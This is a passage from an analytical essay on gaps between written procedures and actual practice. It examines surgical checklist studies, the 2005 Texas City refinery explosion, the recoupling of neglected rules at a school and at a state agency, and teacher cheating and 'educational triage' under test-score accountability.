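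A third possibility is that Ontario's hospitals were already making the most useful checks. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues point out that accreditors had long required hospitals to mark the site and verify the patient's identity, and that North American hospitals had monitored oxygen during surgery for decades. If staff already made these checks reliably, the checklist had fewer omissions to prevent. The 2009 study included hospitals with much higher death rates, and according to Biffl and colleagues, five of its eight hospitals had no significant improvement in the outcomes measured.

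The early results may also have been exaggerated. Urbach and colleagues note that the 2009 study found a reduction in deaths larger than the combined effect of the checklist's individual parts, and that earlier research had judged that far fewer than half of surgical deaths were preventable. Staff who knew researchers were studying them may have taken more care in general. Journals are also more likely to publish a hospital's success than its failure.

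Some later studies had an additional bias, because staff complete checklists more often for patients who are less likely to die. Suppose a hospital performs 900 planned operations and 100 emergency ones, and five patients die in each group, for an overall death rate of 1 percent. The hospital then introduces a checklist that has no effect, and staff complete it only for the planned operations. Among patients with a completed checklist, the death rate is 5 in 900, or 0.56 percent. Comparing them with all earlier patients would suggest that the checklist had almost halved mortality.

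Something like this probably happened at a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, where teams fully completed the checklist in 39 percent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77 percent lower when teams completed it and 57 percent higher when they did not use it. Skipping the checklist can hardly have made surgery more dangerous than it was before the list existed, so the higher odds more likely arose because teams skipped it when patients were very ill.

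Most of the difference in this result may come from which patients got the full checklist, although people often cite the result as evidence that following the checklist faithfully matters. The Ontario study avoided this problem by counting all patients after adoption, whether or not staff had completed the list.

### Norway, South Carolina and Scotland

When the Ontario study appeared, nobody had tested the checklist in a randomized trial. Haugen and colleagues published one the following year, conducted in two Norwegian hospitals. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which the participating surgical specialties all started without the checklist and then adopted it one after another, in random order, until all were using it.

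This design helps separate the effect of the checklist from improvements that would have happened anyway. Midway through the trial, some specialties are using the list and others are still waiting. If a better anesthetic arrives then, patients in both groups should benefit. If only the specialties using the checklist improve, and each does so soon after adopting it, the checklist is a more likely cause. The design is also easier to accept than one that permanently denies the list to some patients, because the hospital can eventually introduce it everywhere.

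O'Leary and colleagues report that complications in the trial fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent and deaths from 1.6 to 1.0 percent. The reduction in complications is the best evidence that the checklist can work in a rich country with good hospitals. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant, so the trial does not confirm that the checklist halves mortality. Staff also knew when they were using the checklist and may have taken more care for that reason.

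The trial found complications in about one patient in five, compared with one in 26 in the Ontario study. The two studies differed in both patients and methods. Urbach and colleagues used administrative data, which they acknowledge is less reliable than chart review for finding complications. Ontario's checklist may therefore have prevented some complications that the data did not capture. This would not apply to deaths, which hospitals are unlikely to miss.

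Later results from South Carolina suggest that how hospitals introduce the checklist matters. In 2017, Haynes and colleagues reported on a voluntary program there that helped hospitals adapt the list and train their teams. At the 14 hospitals that completed the program, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 percent in 2010 to 2.84 percent in 2013, while at the state's other hospitals it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent. A statewide trend is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but hospitals that chose to finish a demanding program may also have been improving in other ways.

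Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that the death rate among surgical inpatients in Scotland fell from 0.76 percent in 2000 to 0.46 percent in 2014. The rate fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and there was no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. However, Scotland adopted the checklist as part of a national patient safety program that also made other changes, so the checklist may account for only part of the fall.

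### Which explanation fits best

It is well established that recorded completion overstates what teams do. Observers have found this in several countries using different methods, and in Copenhagen they compared records with recordings of the same operations. Ontario's recorded completion rate of 98 percent or more is therefore poor evidence that teams there made the checks. But the overstatement alone doesn't show that patients would have done better if teams had made them.

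The teams mostly did what they would have done without a checklist, and skipped much of the conversation it was supposed to add. In Colorado, they almost always confirmed the patient and procedure, which was already normal practice. They were much less likely to introduce themselves (30 percent), discuss the anesthesiologist's concerns (39 percent) or mention the expected blood loss (19 percent). Copenhagen's time-outs had a similar pattern.

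If Ontario's teams did the same, poor fidelity and good earlier practice belong to the same explanation. The checklist would have prevented few omissions, because staff were already making the familiar checks, and done little for teamwork, because they left out the talking. The Canadian interviews support this. Many hospitals had changed the list to fit their existing routines, and small hospitals were more likely to drop the introductions. Most of Ontario's hospitals provided some special intervention or education with the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training.

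This seems to be the best explanation of why Ontario saw so little benefit, along with the likelihood that the 2009 study exaggerated the benefit any hospital could expect. The explanation also fits the better results from South Carolina, where hospitals put more effort into training. It remains an inference, because no one has measured both how faithfully staff carry out the checklist and how patients fare in a way that rules out the main alternative.

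Video makes such a study feasible. Møller and colleagues cite 2024 research that found patients did better when teams performed the checklist well. But teams may perform it well because the patient is stable and the day is calm, the same problem as in the Dutch study. A better test would randomly choose which hospitals receive team training, film the checklist at every hospital, trained or not, and count the outcomes of all patients, including those whose teams skipped the checklist.

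## The Texas City refinery: start-up procedures under production pressure

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance and departed from the written start-up procedure in several ways. Most of these departures were customary, and the unit's computers had recorded them in earlier start-ups that ended safely. Unlike the surgical records, this evidence doesn't depend on people ticking boxes. Investigators could also explain the physical process that caused the harm.

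The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, conducted 370 interviews and examined five years of data from the unit's control system. Its members approved the report 5–0, according to a Board statement (2007).

### The tower and the written procedure

The explosion began with a 170-foot distillation tower. The tower separated raffinate, a liquid used in gasoline and other fuels, into a lighter and a heavier part. Pumps fed raffinate in near the middle, and a furnace heated it. The lighter part rose as vapor and left through a pipe at the top. The heavier part drained from the bottom through a valve that controlled the liquid level in the tower.

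Operators were supposed to keep only a few feet of liquid in the bottom of the tower. A gauge covered a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet and showed the level as a percentage of that span. Once the liquid rose above the span, operators had no ready way to tell how much the tower held. One alarm was set to sound at 72 percent and a second, independent alarm at about 78 percent.

If the pressure rose too high, relief valves released the tower's contents into a drum with a stack open to the air. A flare would have burned the vapor, but neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until 1999, had connected one.

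The start-up procedure required staff to check the alarms, instruments and control valves, correct unsafe conditions, confirm that there were enough people, and go through the steps together. They were then to fill the tower until the gauge read 50 percent, about 6.5 feet. While they heated the tower to 275°F, by no more than 50°F an hour, the bottom valve, set to automatic, would send the heavier liquid to storage. Separate BP policies called for experienced supervision and a formal safety review, which included clearing nonessential people from the area.

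### What the crew did

The Board reconstructed the departures in roughly this order:

1. Nobody held the formal safety review, because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied to this unit.
2. Operators had reported that the level gauge was inaccurate, but supervisors postponed the repair because they thought there was too little time. On March 22 a supervisor stopped technicians from checking the remaining alarms, also for lack of time, and initialed the checks as complete.
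3. Early on March 23, the night operator filled the tower until the gauge read 99 percent. It actually held 13 feet of liquid. The first alarm sounded and stayed on, but the second failed. The night shift then stopped the start-up for the day shift to resume, which the procedure did not cover, and left no record of the completed steps.
4. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late, had no handover from the night shift, and did not go through the procedure with the crew.
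5. At 9:40 a.m. the control-room operator opened the bottom valve for three minutes and closed it again. At 9:51 the crew resumed pumping raffinate in. The operator thought he had instructions not to send the heavier liquid to storage, while his colleagues outside thought the instruction concerned the lighter liquid.
6. At 10:47 the supervisor left because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him.
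7. The crew heated the tower by 73°F an hour, and the temperature reached 307°F.

The wrongly calibrated gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m. it read 78 percent, or 7.9 feet, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. The operator, concerned that nothing was leaving the tower, had started opening the valve at 12:42, but liquid did not flow out until 12:59. This hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming raffinate, so opening the valve heated the tower further.

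The liquid expanded and spilled into the pipe at the top. The relief valves opened, the drum overfilled, and a geyser of flammable liquid rose from the stack. An idling truck probably ignited the resulting vapor cloud, which exploded at 1:20. All the dead were contractors who were not needed for the start-up. They were working in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

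A simple calculation would have exposed the danger. Raffinate was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour. The full tower held about 154,800 gallons, so with the valve closed it would fill from a level of 13 feet in about four hours, or sooner as the liquid expanded. The control system wrongly showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even if that had been true, the tower would have filled in about five hours. But the flows in and out appeared on different screens, and neither the procedure nor the operator's training explained how to compare them.

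### The earlier start-ups

The Board counted how often similar things had happened in the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the last one.

| What happened | Start-ups out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the gauge's range | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded the alarm point in the procedure | 14 |
| Level and pressure both stayed within limits | 1 |

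The liquid level in the tower often swung sharply during start-up, and if it fell too far, the furnace could lose its flow of liquid, shut down and possibly be damaged. To prevent this, operators overfilled the tower and often controlled the bottom valve by hand. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm sounded 65 times and was on for more than 50 hours in total, while the low-level alarm sounded nine times and was on for about five hours.

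The crews were guarding against the danger they knew about. BP had not trained them in the dangers of overfilling, and its list of safe operating limits gave no maximum level for the tower. The procedure didn't address the swings in level. The control system had recorded these swings for years, so they were foreseeable, unlike many of the faults Xerox's technicians met.

Managers certified the start-up procedure every year as current and complete, although it left out several changes to the equipment, including new settings for the relief valves. Operators could also mark any step "not applicable" and use another method, without the hazard analysis that BP's policy required for such changes. The procedure's introduction called it a guide, but federal safety rules treat such procedures as required instructions.

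The annual certificate therefore recorded a sign-off but had little connection to the work. Managers could have compared the procedure with the control system's data, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the departures from it. BP had a program for reporting when units exceeded their operating limits, but nobody had activated its reports to managers. The program would have missed the overfilling anyway, because it had no upper limit for the tower's level.

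In some respects the last start-up was more cautious than usual. The crew heated the tower by 73°F an hour, while the rate exceeded 100°F in most of the 19 start-ups and 150°F in six. The important difference was that the crew pumped liquid in for about three hours while letting almost none out. Their custom of filling the tower beyond the gauge's range made this mistake harder to notice, because an alarm that sounded in most start-ups gave operators little reason to suspect that the tower was filling to the top.

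BP's own investigators put more weight on the crew's conduct. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report identified staff's failure to follow established policies and procedures as a critical factor. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) lists the position of the trailers and the design of the stack among the investigators' other factors.

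BP was probably right that the crew could have prevented the explosion by following the procedure, particularly the step that would have let liquid out. But this doesn't explain why one crew after another didn't follow it. Managers had already begun a campaign in 2004, after serious accidents elsewhere in the refinery, to stop deliberate rule-breaking by punishing those responsible. They did not correct the start-up procedure, so operators still had to choose between following it and protecting the furnace.

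### Budgets, staffing and production targets

Texas City's managers were under pressure to cut costs for most of the period before the explosion. Maintenance spending fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, according to a 2002 internal BP analysis cited by the Board. In 1999 BP set a target of cutting fixed costs by 25 percent, which Texas City nearly met. In late 2004 executives called for another 25 percent cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager persuaded them to restore less than half of the money.

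The cuts affected training and control-room staffing. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. In 1999 BP merged two control-room jobs into one, and it later gave that operator a third unit to run. BP estimated that running all three units normally took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, which left little time for a start-up. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended a second operator for start-ups, but managers provided one only for certain parts of the process.

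The refinery also applied outcome pressure, meaning that it rewarded or penalized results regardless of how staff achieved them. Half of the staff bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003–2004 the only safety measure in the bonus was the rate of personal injuries, which is a poor indicator of explosion risk. In 2003 managers also stopped counting tasks meant to prevent major accidents toward bonuses. The completion rate for these tasks fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the fall to this change.

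The evidence linking these pressures to particular departures from procedure is strongest for the unfinished alarm checks and the postponed gauge repair, because supervisors gave lack of time as the reason. The Board also ties the cuts closely to weak training and thin staffing. The head of training called the move to computer-based courses "definitely a cost decision." But nobody can know whether a better-trained operator, or a second one, would have opened the valve in time.

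The control-room operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The Board concludes that fatigue likely contributed to the accident by impairing the crew's judgment. This is plausible, but the wrong gauge reading and the confused instructions might also have misled a rested crew.

The connection is weakest for the habit of overfilling the tower. The Board attributes this habit to the operators' wish to protect the furnace and avoid delays, and to a procedure that did not address the problem. Avoiding delays is a kind of production pressure, but operators might have developed the same habit in a well-funded refinery. The start-up records cannot show whether the habit predates the 1999 cuts, because they begin in April 2000.

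BP increased maintenance spending at Texas City by 33 percent in 2003–2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so it does not show that the pressure had eased. Good evidence supports the Board's broad finding that cost-cutting and production pressure impaired safety at the refinery, but it does not show that budget cuts caused every departure from procedure on March 23.

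### Three accounts of drift

Researchers often attribute accidents like this one to drift, in which practice gradually moves away from procedure through small departures that each seem to work. Three well-known accounts of drift differ on why it happens.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described three limits on work: financial failure, an unacceptable workload, and an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid the first, and staff find easier methods to avoid the second. Both tend to bring the work closer to an accident. People may not notice, because a hazardous plant has several layers of protection, and a departure from procedure that weakens one layer usually has no visible effect.

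Rasmussen's account predicts that departures from procedure will mostly save money or effort and become more common as pressure increases. The missed repair, the skipped checks and the single operator fit this well. Overfilling the tower fits less well, because controlling the valve by hand presumably took more effort than leaving it on automatic. The Board's totals combine all five years, so they do not show whether departures became more common.

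However, BP lowered the tower's pressure limit in 2003, and the relief valves, which had opened at 70 pounds per square inch, now opened at about 40. The pressure rose above 40 in nine of the 19 start-ups. In two start-ups between the beginning of 2003 and the disaster, the pressure probably opened the valves, but nobody investigated. The refinery may therefore have become more dangerous partly because crews kept their old habits after the equipment changed, which would have brought them closer to releasing flammable material.

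The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people, because seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. They analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights, then used the damage they had accepted as the standard for judging the next case.

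She found that the engineers had largely followed NASA's rules. Her account therefore predicts that people will notice a warning, discuss it and officially accept it. This did not happen with the tower, since the engineers and supervisors said they did not know about the high levels. The operators had come to see a 97 percent reading as normal, but only informally.

The stack is a better example of what Vaughan described. The Board found eight serious incidents involving it between 1994 and 2004, six of which produced a flammable cloud at or near ground level. Company standards required replacing such stacks with safer equipment, such as a flare, during major modifications. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment and did not add a flare. Managers later defended the decision by calling the work a "replacement in kind." In 2002 BP engineers proposed a flare, but the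 company chose a cheaper option. Several official decisions had therefore left the hazard in place, although cost also mattered, as Rasmussen would expect.

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook uses the term "practical drift" to describe how each group gradually replaces general rules with methods that suit its own work. This drift can go on safely for years if the groups seldom depend closely on one another. When they suddenly do, each may assume that the others are still following the written rules.

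On Snook's account, failures occur where groups have to coordinate, even if each group's habits are sensible and nobody is trying to save money. Texas City had several failures of this kind. The day crew took over a partly completed start-up with almost no record of it, and the control-room operator and his colleagues understood the instructions about storage differently. One manager left a morning meeting believing the start-up would not go ahead. The people in the trailers depended on others to clear the area before a dangerous operation.

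This seems the best explanation of why the last start-up ended differently, because overfilling was common but stopping halfway and handing over to another crew was unusual. Rasmussen's account is more useful for explaining why the gauge was broken and why there was only one operator, and Vaughan's helps most with the stack. The accounts can all be partly right, but "drift" explains little unless one specifies whose practice changed and why the change seemed acceptable.

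### Plants that never explode

A skeptic might object that investigators look for departures only after an accident, and that they might find just as many at a safe refinery if they examined it as closely. This objection has some support. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP tolerated serious deviations from safe practice at all five of its US refineries. In ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), the Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, says that many other companies had similar shortcomings to differing degrees, but she was referring to their emphasis on personal injuries over major hazards, not to the number of departures.

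The record of 19 start-ups does not resolve the objection. Liquid rose above the gauge's range in 15 of them, including the one that ended in the explosion. Even if this departure had no effect on the risk, a single explosion would have had a 15 in 19 chance, or 79 percent, of happening in one of those 15. The counts are good evidence that the departure was customary but almost no evidence that it was dangerous.

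Collecting more accident reports would not show how often crews overfill towers without an accident. The Board cites a review of 900 distillation tower malfunctions, which found that high liquid levels caused or accompanied many of those at the base of the tower. It also describes a 1994 accident at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where operators pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while the outlet was closed and instrument readings were faulty. These cases show that overfilling is a hazard, but they include only towers where something went wrong.

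To learn whether departures from start-up procedures make accidents more likely, researchers would need to record departures the same way at many plants, including plants without accidents, preferably before anyone knew the outcome. They could then compare how often start-ups with and without a given departure led to a release of flammable material. Releases are more common than explosions, so researchers would not have to wait for a disaster. They would also have to account for the age and condition of the equipment, because crews may depart from procedures more often when the equipment works badly.

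No published study appears to have compared refinery start-ups in which crews followed the procedure with those in which they did not. In 1996, Amoco analyzed 15 years of operations and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than during normal running. This supports extra care during start-ups, but the analysis did not separate crews by whether they followed the procedure.

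The objection is weaker for the explosion itself. The physical evidence shows how pumping liquid into a tower with its outlet closed led to the release, and we can conclude that this was a cause without statistics from other plants. The missing comparison matters for the broader claim that departures from procedure make accidents more likely. That claim may hold for some departures and not others, since a crew can make a plant safer by departing from a bad procedure. At Texas City, keeping the level high protected the furnace but also made it harder for the crew to notice that the tower was overflowing.

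## A school and a state agency where paper rules were enforced

Before the explosion at Texas City, managers had punished operators to stop them from breaking rules, but had not corrected a faulty start-up procedure. This was an attempt at recoupling, which means making practice match a neglected procedure. Two studies describe recoupling from inside an organization, one at an American elementary school and the other at a government agency in a post-Communist country. A new principal put the neglected rule into effect at the school, and new staff did so at the agency.

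However, a rule can take effect without achieving its purpose. The best evidence comes from American schools in the 1990s and 2000s, when officials began to reward and punish schools based on their pupils' test scores.

### Certified teachers and unwatched lessons

Schools were the original example of decoupling. In a 1978 essay, *The Structure of Educational Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan drew on research in the San Francisco Bay Area to argue that American schools tightly controlled who counted as a certified teacher, which grade each pupil belonged to, and which subjects the curriculum contained. But officials seldom inspected lessons. A parent could be sure that a certified teacher was teaching fourth-grade mathematics, but not that the pupils in two fourth-grade classrooms were learning the same things.

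Besides protecting outsiders' confidence in the schools, this arrangement gave teachers a good deal of freedom, and they built their working routines around it.

Later research suggests that classrooms were never as isolated as this implies. In *Beyond Decoupling* (2004), Cynthia Coburn studied how California teachers responded to changing ideas about how to teach reading. Teachers sometimes ignored a new approach or adopted it only in appearance, but more often they absorbed it into what they already did. A teacher told to use more literature might add new books to her old lessons. An inspector could easily record this as compliance, or a sociologist as decoupling.

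### A principal who took accountability literally

In American education, "accountability" is the idea that schools should be held responsible for their pupils' results, usually measured by tests. By the late 1990s most urban schools professed it. In *The Myth Incarnate*, Tim Hallett (2010) asked what happens when a school that has only professed such an idea starts to practice it.

Hallett spent two years observing and interviewing staff at an urban elementary school he calls Costen. Under earlier principals, the school had accepted accountability in principle, but teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. A new principal, whom he calls Mrs. Kox, saw enforcing accountability as her job. She monitored classrooms closely and pressed teachers to change established practices to match the official requirements.

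The teachers called the result "turmoil". Their loss of autonomy would explain some resentment, but Hallett argues that they had also lost their shared understandings of what a good day's work looked like and what they could expect of one another. He uses the term "epistemic distress" for this loss and the uncertainty that came with it, as routines that had been acceptable for years were suddenly in doubt and teachers could no longer be sure which of their judgments would stand.

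The conflict then became political. Teachers came to describe the years before Kox as a time when the school was orderly and worked well, and they used this picture of the past against her. Hallett helped to develop an approach called inhabited institutionalism. *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), an overview of the approach, stresses that outside pressures shape how people deal with one another without fully determining it. On this view, accountability had no fixed meaning that Kox could impose. At Costen it came to mean surveillance by a particular principal, because that was how teachers experienced it.

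One school can't show how much of the turmoil came from recoupling and how much from Kox. A more tactful principal might have enforced the same rules with less conflict, and a harsh one might have provoked a revolt without enforcing anything. Hallett's argument is more persuasive on Meyer and Rowan's narrower prediction that attempts to control the work in such organizations would cause conflict, because he watched it happen and could say what the conflict was about. His study also can't show whether pupils learned more than they would have under the old arrangement, because there was no similar school to compare with Costen.

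Other schools tightened control with less confrontation. *Organizational Routines as Coupling Mechanisms* (2011), by James Spillane, Leigh Mesler Parise and Jennifer Sherer, describes school leaders who built official standards into regular routines, such as periodic tests whose results teachers reviewed together. These routines connected teaching to policy selectively, focusing mostly on the subjects the state tested.

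Principals can also protect their staff from turmoil by helping them stage lessons for evaluators. Duncan studied how principals carried out state-required teacher evaluations. To ease the stress on teachers, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show" for the formal visit, and sometimes helped. The evaluator saw a lesson that followed district policy, unlike the teacher's everyday lessons. Duncan calls this "instantiated recoupling" because practice matches policy only for the visit.

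The evaluator did see a lesson of the required kind and may have recorded it accurately, so this is not quite the same as ticking a box for a check that nobody made. The mistake would be to treat that lesson as typical of the teacher's work. Announced inspections make this mistake easy in any organization, and the surgical teams in Basel who reliably introduced themselves in front of visible observers may be another example. A staged lesson does show that the teacher can teach in the prescribed way, so an evaluator who sees a good one can rule out lack of skill as the reason the teacher's usual lessons differ from it.

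### The agency that hired believers

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a slower recoupling that nobody at the top had intended. The agency he studied, in a post-Communist country, adopted a budgeting procedure that was supposed to allocate money by calculation, but senior officials kept allocating it at their own discretion.

These officials had made their careers under the old system. They disliked the new procedure partly because it reflected a view of government they did not share, and they decided to adopt it only on paper. Somebody still had to produce the calculations and documents that outsiders expected to see, and the older officials had neither the training nor the desire to do this.

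So the agency recruited specialists who understood the procedure and tended to believe in it, as people often do after spending years learning a method. Their job was to maintain a budget process that did not decide the budget. As they grew in number and influence, they began to use the procedure for its stated purpose, and it eventually replaced the discretionary system.

The older officials' decision had therefore contributed to its own undoing. An organization that needs skill to maintain a facade will bring in skilled people, who are the most likely to object that it is a facade. They also know how to do the actual work, which removes a common obstacle to reform.

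A simpler explanation is that the old officials would have retired anyway and any successors would have budgeted in the modern way. Tilcsik's account depends on the hiring done for appearances having brought in people with different beliefs from those the agency would otherwise have hired. Comparing agencies could test this. Some pay outside consultants to prepare the documents that donors or ministries want, and the consultants leave when the documents are finished. If Tilcsik is right, these agencies should take longer to put their written procedures into practice than agencies that employ their own specialists.

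We should expect recoupling of Tilcsik's kind only where the paperwork is difficult and the people who do it can rise within the organization. A nurse who ticks the boxes on a surgical checklist needs no special training for it, and filling in the form gives her no more power over the surgeon.

Costen and the agency differ most in who had to change. Kox asked teachers to give up routines they had made themselves, and they fought her. At the agency, much of the change happened because different people were doing the work, so fewer people had to abandon a way of working they believed in. This was probably less painful, but waiting for a generation of teachers to leave would take too long for a principal who wants better teaching next year.

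### Teachers who changed the answers

Kox enforced accountability by watching how teachers worked. Officials can instead enforce results, which seems to make decoupling impossible, since a school cannot merely pretend to have higher scores. Chicago began to do this with a standardized test in 1996. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach minimum scores to move up, and the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. Staff at schools on probation could lose their posts.

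Some teachers responded by altering their pupils' answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) developed a way to detect this by combining two kinds of evidence. They used question-by-question answers from Chicago elementary schools between 1993 and 2000.

The first was an unusual jump in scores that did not last. Pupils whose reading has really improved should keep most of the gain the following year, but a gain that came from a teacher correcting their answer sheets should vanish when they take the next test with someone else. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classrooms that ranked very high for growth in one year and very low in the next.

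The second was a suspicious pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may change the answers to the same block of questions on many sheets, so the researchers looked for identical runs of answers that pupils were unlikely to have produced independently. They also looked for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and Stephen Dubner describe a sixth-grade class in which 15 of 22 pupils gave the same six correct answers in a row near the end of the test, where the questions were harder. The class's average score had risen from a grade level of 4.1 to 5.8 in a year. After another year of school it had fallen to 5.5, which suggests that the sixth-grade score was inflated.

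Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classrooms cheated by comparing how often suspicious answer patterns appeared in classrooms with ordinary score changes and in those with extreme ones. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary classrooms have suspicious patterns. If 1,000 classrooms with extreme score changes were honest too, about 50 of them should have such patterns. If 200 do, cheating probably accounts for about 150 of them.

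They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because the method cannot detect teachers who give pupils extra time or who change answers carefully enough to leave no pattern. Cheating was more common in classrooms with low earlier scores, and it increased in low-achieving classrooms after Chicago raised the stakes. This is what one would expect if teachers were responding to the threat, because schools far above the threshold had little to fear.

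An estimate like this depends on the assumption that excellent teaching does not itself produce strange runs of answers. The researchers were able to check this in 2002, when Chicago's school district retested about 120 classrooms and kept the answer sheets out of teachers' hands. Some of the classrooms were suspected of cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and others served as ordinary controls. The results strongly supported the method. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by more than a full grade level on average, while the classrooms that had made gains without suspicious answers kept them.

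The district dismissed some of the teachers, and Levitt and Dubner report that cheating fell by more than 30 percent the next year. Enforcement had given teachers a reason to cheat, and further enforcement reduced the cheating only after someone had looked beyond the scores.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Most teachers did not cheat, but they could still raise a school's rating without breaking any rule. *Below the Bubble* (Jennifer Booher-Jennings, 2005) describes how teachers did this at an urban elementary school in Texas. The state rated schools largely by the percentage of pupils who passed its tests, so teachers used practice scores to sort pupils into those who were safe, those who might pass with extra help, and those who almost certainly would not. The middle group, known as "bubble kids", got the extra help.

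This is hard to resist because of how the pass rate is calculated. Suppose a class has 20 pupils and the pass mark is 70. A teacher who raises one pupil's score from 67 to 71 increases the pass rate by five percentage points. If she spends the same hours raising another pupil's score from 30 to 50, she has probably done more good, but the pass rate doesn't change.

Staff had less reason to spend time on pupils who did not count toward the rating, including those who had joined the school after a certain date in the fall. Referring weak pupils to special education could also keep their scores out of the total. Booher-Jennings calls the practice "educational triage". She found that teachers did not generally see it as cynical. The district encouraged them to let data guide their decisions, and dividing the class by practice scores seemed to follow that advice.

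The school followed its procedure by giving the tests, analyzing the results and directing help according to the analysis. But if the purpose was for all pupils to learn to read, the procedure worked badly for the weakest ones, which makes this a case of means–ends decoupling.

An ethnography of one school can show how triage works but not how common it is. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for its effects in Chicago by comparing the test scores of pupils under new accountability rules with those of earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range made clear gains in reading and mathematics, but the lowest-scoring pupils did not. Teachers who concentrated on pupils close to passing would have produced this pattern, but so would any new teaching pitched at the middle of the class.

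Rising scores may also exaggerate how much pupils have learned. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that scores on Chicago's own high-stakes test rose sharply after 1996. But younger pupils did no better on a separate state test that carried few consequences, so much of their apparent progress was probably specific to the high-stakes test. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies.

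National results are more encouraging. No Child Left Behind, a federal law signed in 2002, required every state to hold schools accountable for test scores. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states that already had such a system with states that introduced one because of the law. They used a national test that carried no rewards or penalties for schools. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, and low-scoring pupils also improved, but it had not raised fourth-grade reading scores.

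So enforcement through test scores seems to have produced some real learning in mathematics, including among the pupils whom triage would neglect. It's not clear why mathematics differed from reading, but one plausible reason is that children learn most of their mathematics at school and much of their vocabulary and general knowledge at home, so teachers would have less control over reading scores.

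### When causes are hard to see

Wijen, writing about standards for matters such as labor conditions and deforestation, gives a general account of when compliance defeats a rule's purpose. He calls a field opaque if it is hard to see what people are doing, what effects their actions have, and how well they are performing. In an opaque field, the people who set a standard cannot easily tell whether adopters are complying, so they write specific and uniform rules, create strong incentives to obey them, and try to spread approved practices everywhere.

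These measures get people to comply. But Wijen argues that where causes are obscure and conditions vary, reaching the goal requires nearly the opposite. People need to consider how the whole system fits together, care about the goal itself, and adapt their methods to local conditions.

Suppose a standard for coffee farms requires a fixed number of shade trees per hectare, which an inspector can count, to protect wildlife. On one farm, the trees shelter birds, as intended. On a drier farm, they compete with the coffee for water, and the farmer clears a patch of forest to make up for the lost crop. Both farms pass the inspection. If the standard let farmers choose how to protect wildlife, the second farmer might find a better way, but another could do nothing and claim to be adapting to local conditions.

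Haack and Schoeneborn reject this trade-off as too static. They point to research suggesting that decoupling is often temporary. When critics expose a firm that has not carried out its environmental policy, its managers may publicly promise to do better. They can then be held to that promise, and become what the researchers call "morally entrapped". A promise made in defense gradually changes what the firm does. Haack and Schoeneborn cite Tilcsik's agency as one case in which symbolic gestures had real consequences.

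They add that governments, firms and campaigners disagree about the goals of such standards and have to work them out together as they go. A period when a firm has adopted a policy but not yet fully put it into practice may therefore be useful, because it gives the firm time to understand what it has promised.

This criticism is fair against any claim that the two gaps must always trade off, but it is weaker against Wijen's main point. Tilcsik's case shows a paper procedure becoming a real one, which closes the gap between policy and practice, but it does not show that the budgets then served the country better. Moral entrapment also depends on critics being able to find out whether a promise has been kept, and opacity prevents this. A firm whose suppliers are scattered over thousands of small farms may go on making promises for a long time without keeping them.

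### What enforcement has to reach

The disclosure rule for share buybacks probably narrowed the gap between what companies announced and what they did, because they had to report on the buybacks themselves. A reading score is a less direct measure of what it is meant to track. It usually rises when a child reads better, but it also rises when a teacher drills the test format or changes a child's answers, and a school's pass rate can rise while its weakest readers don't improve.

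Enforcement is therefore most likely to make a rule serve its purpose again when the easiest way to comply also serves that purpose. Officials can sometimes arrange this by changing what they measure. If Texas had credited schools for every pupil's progress, the teacher in the earlier example would have gained more from the pupil who went from 30 to 50 than from the one who went from 67 to 71, though she would still have had a reason to teach to the test.

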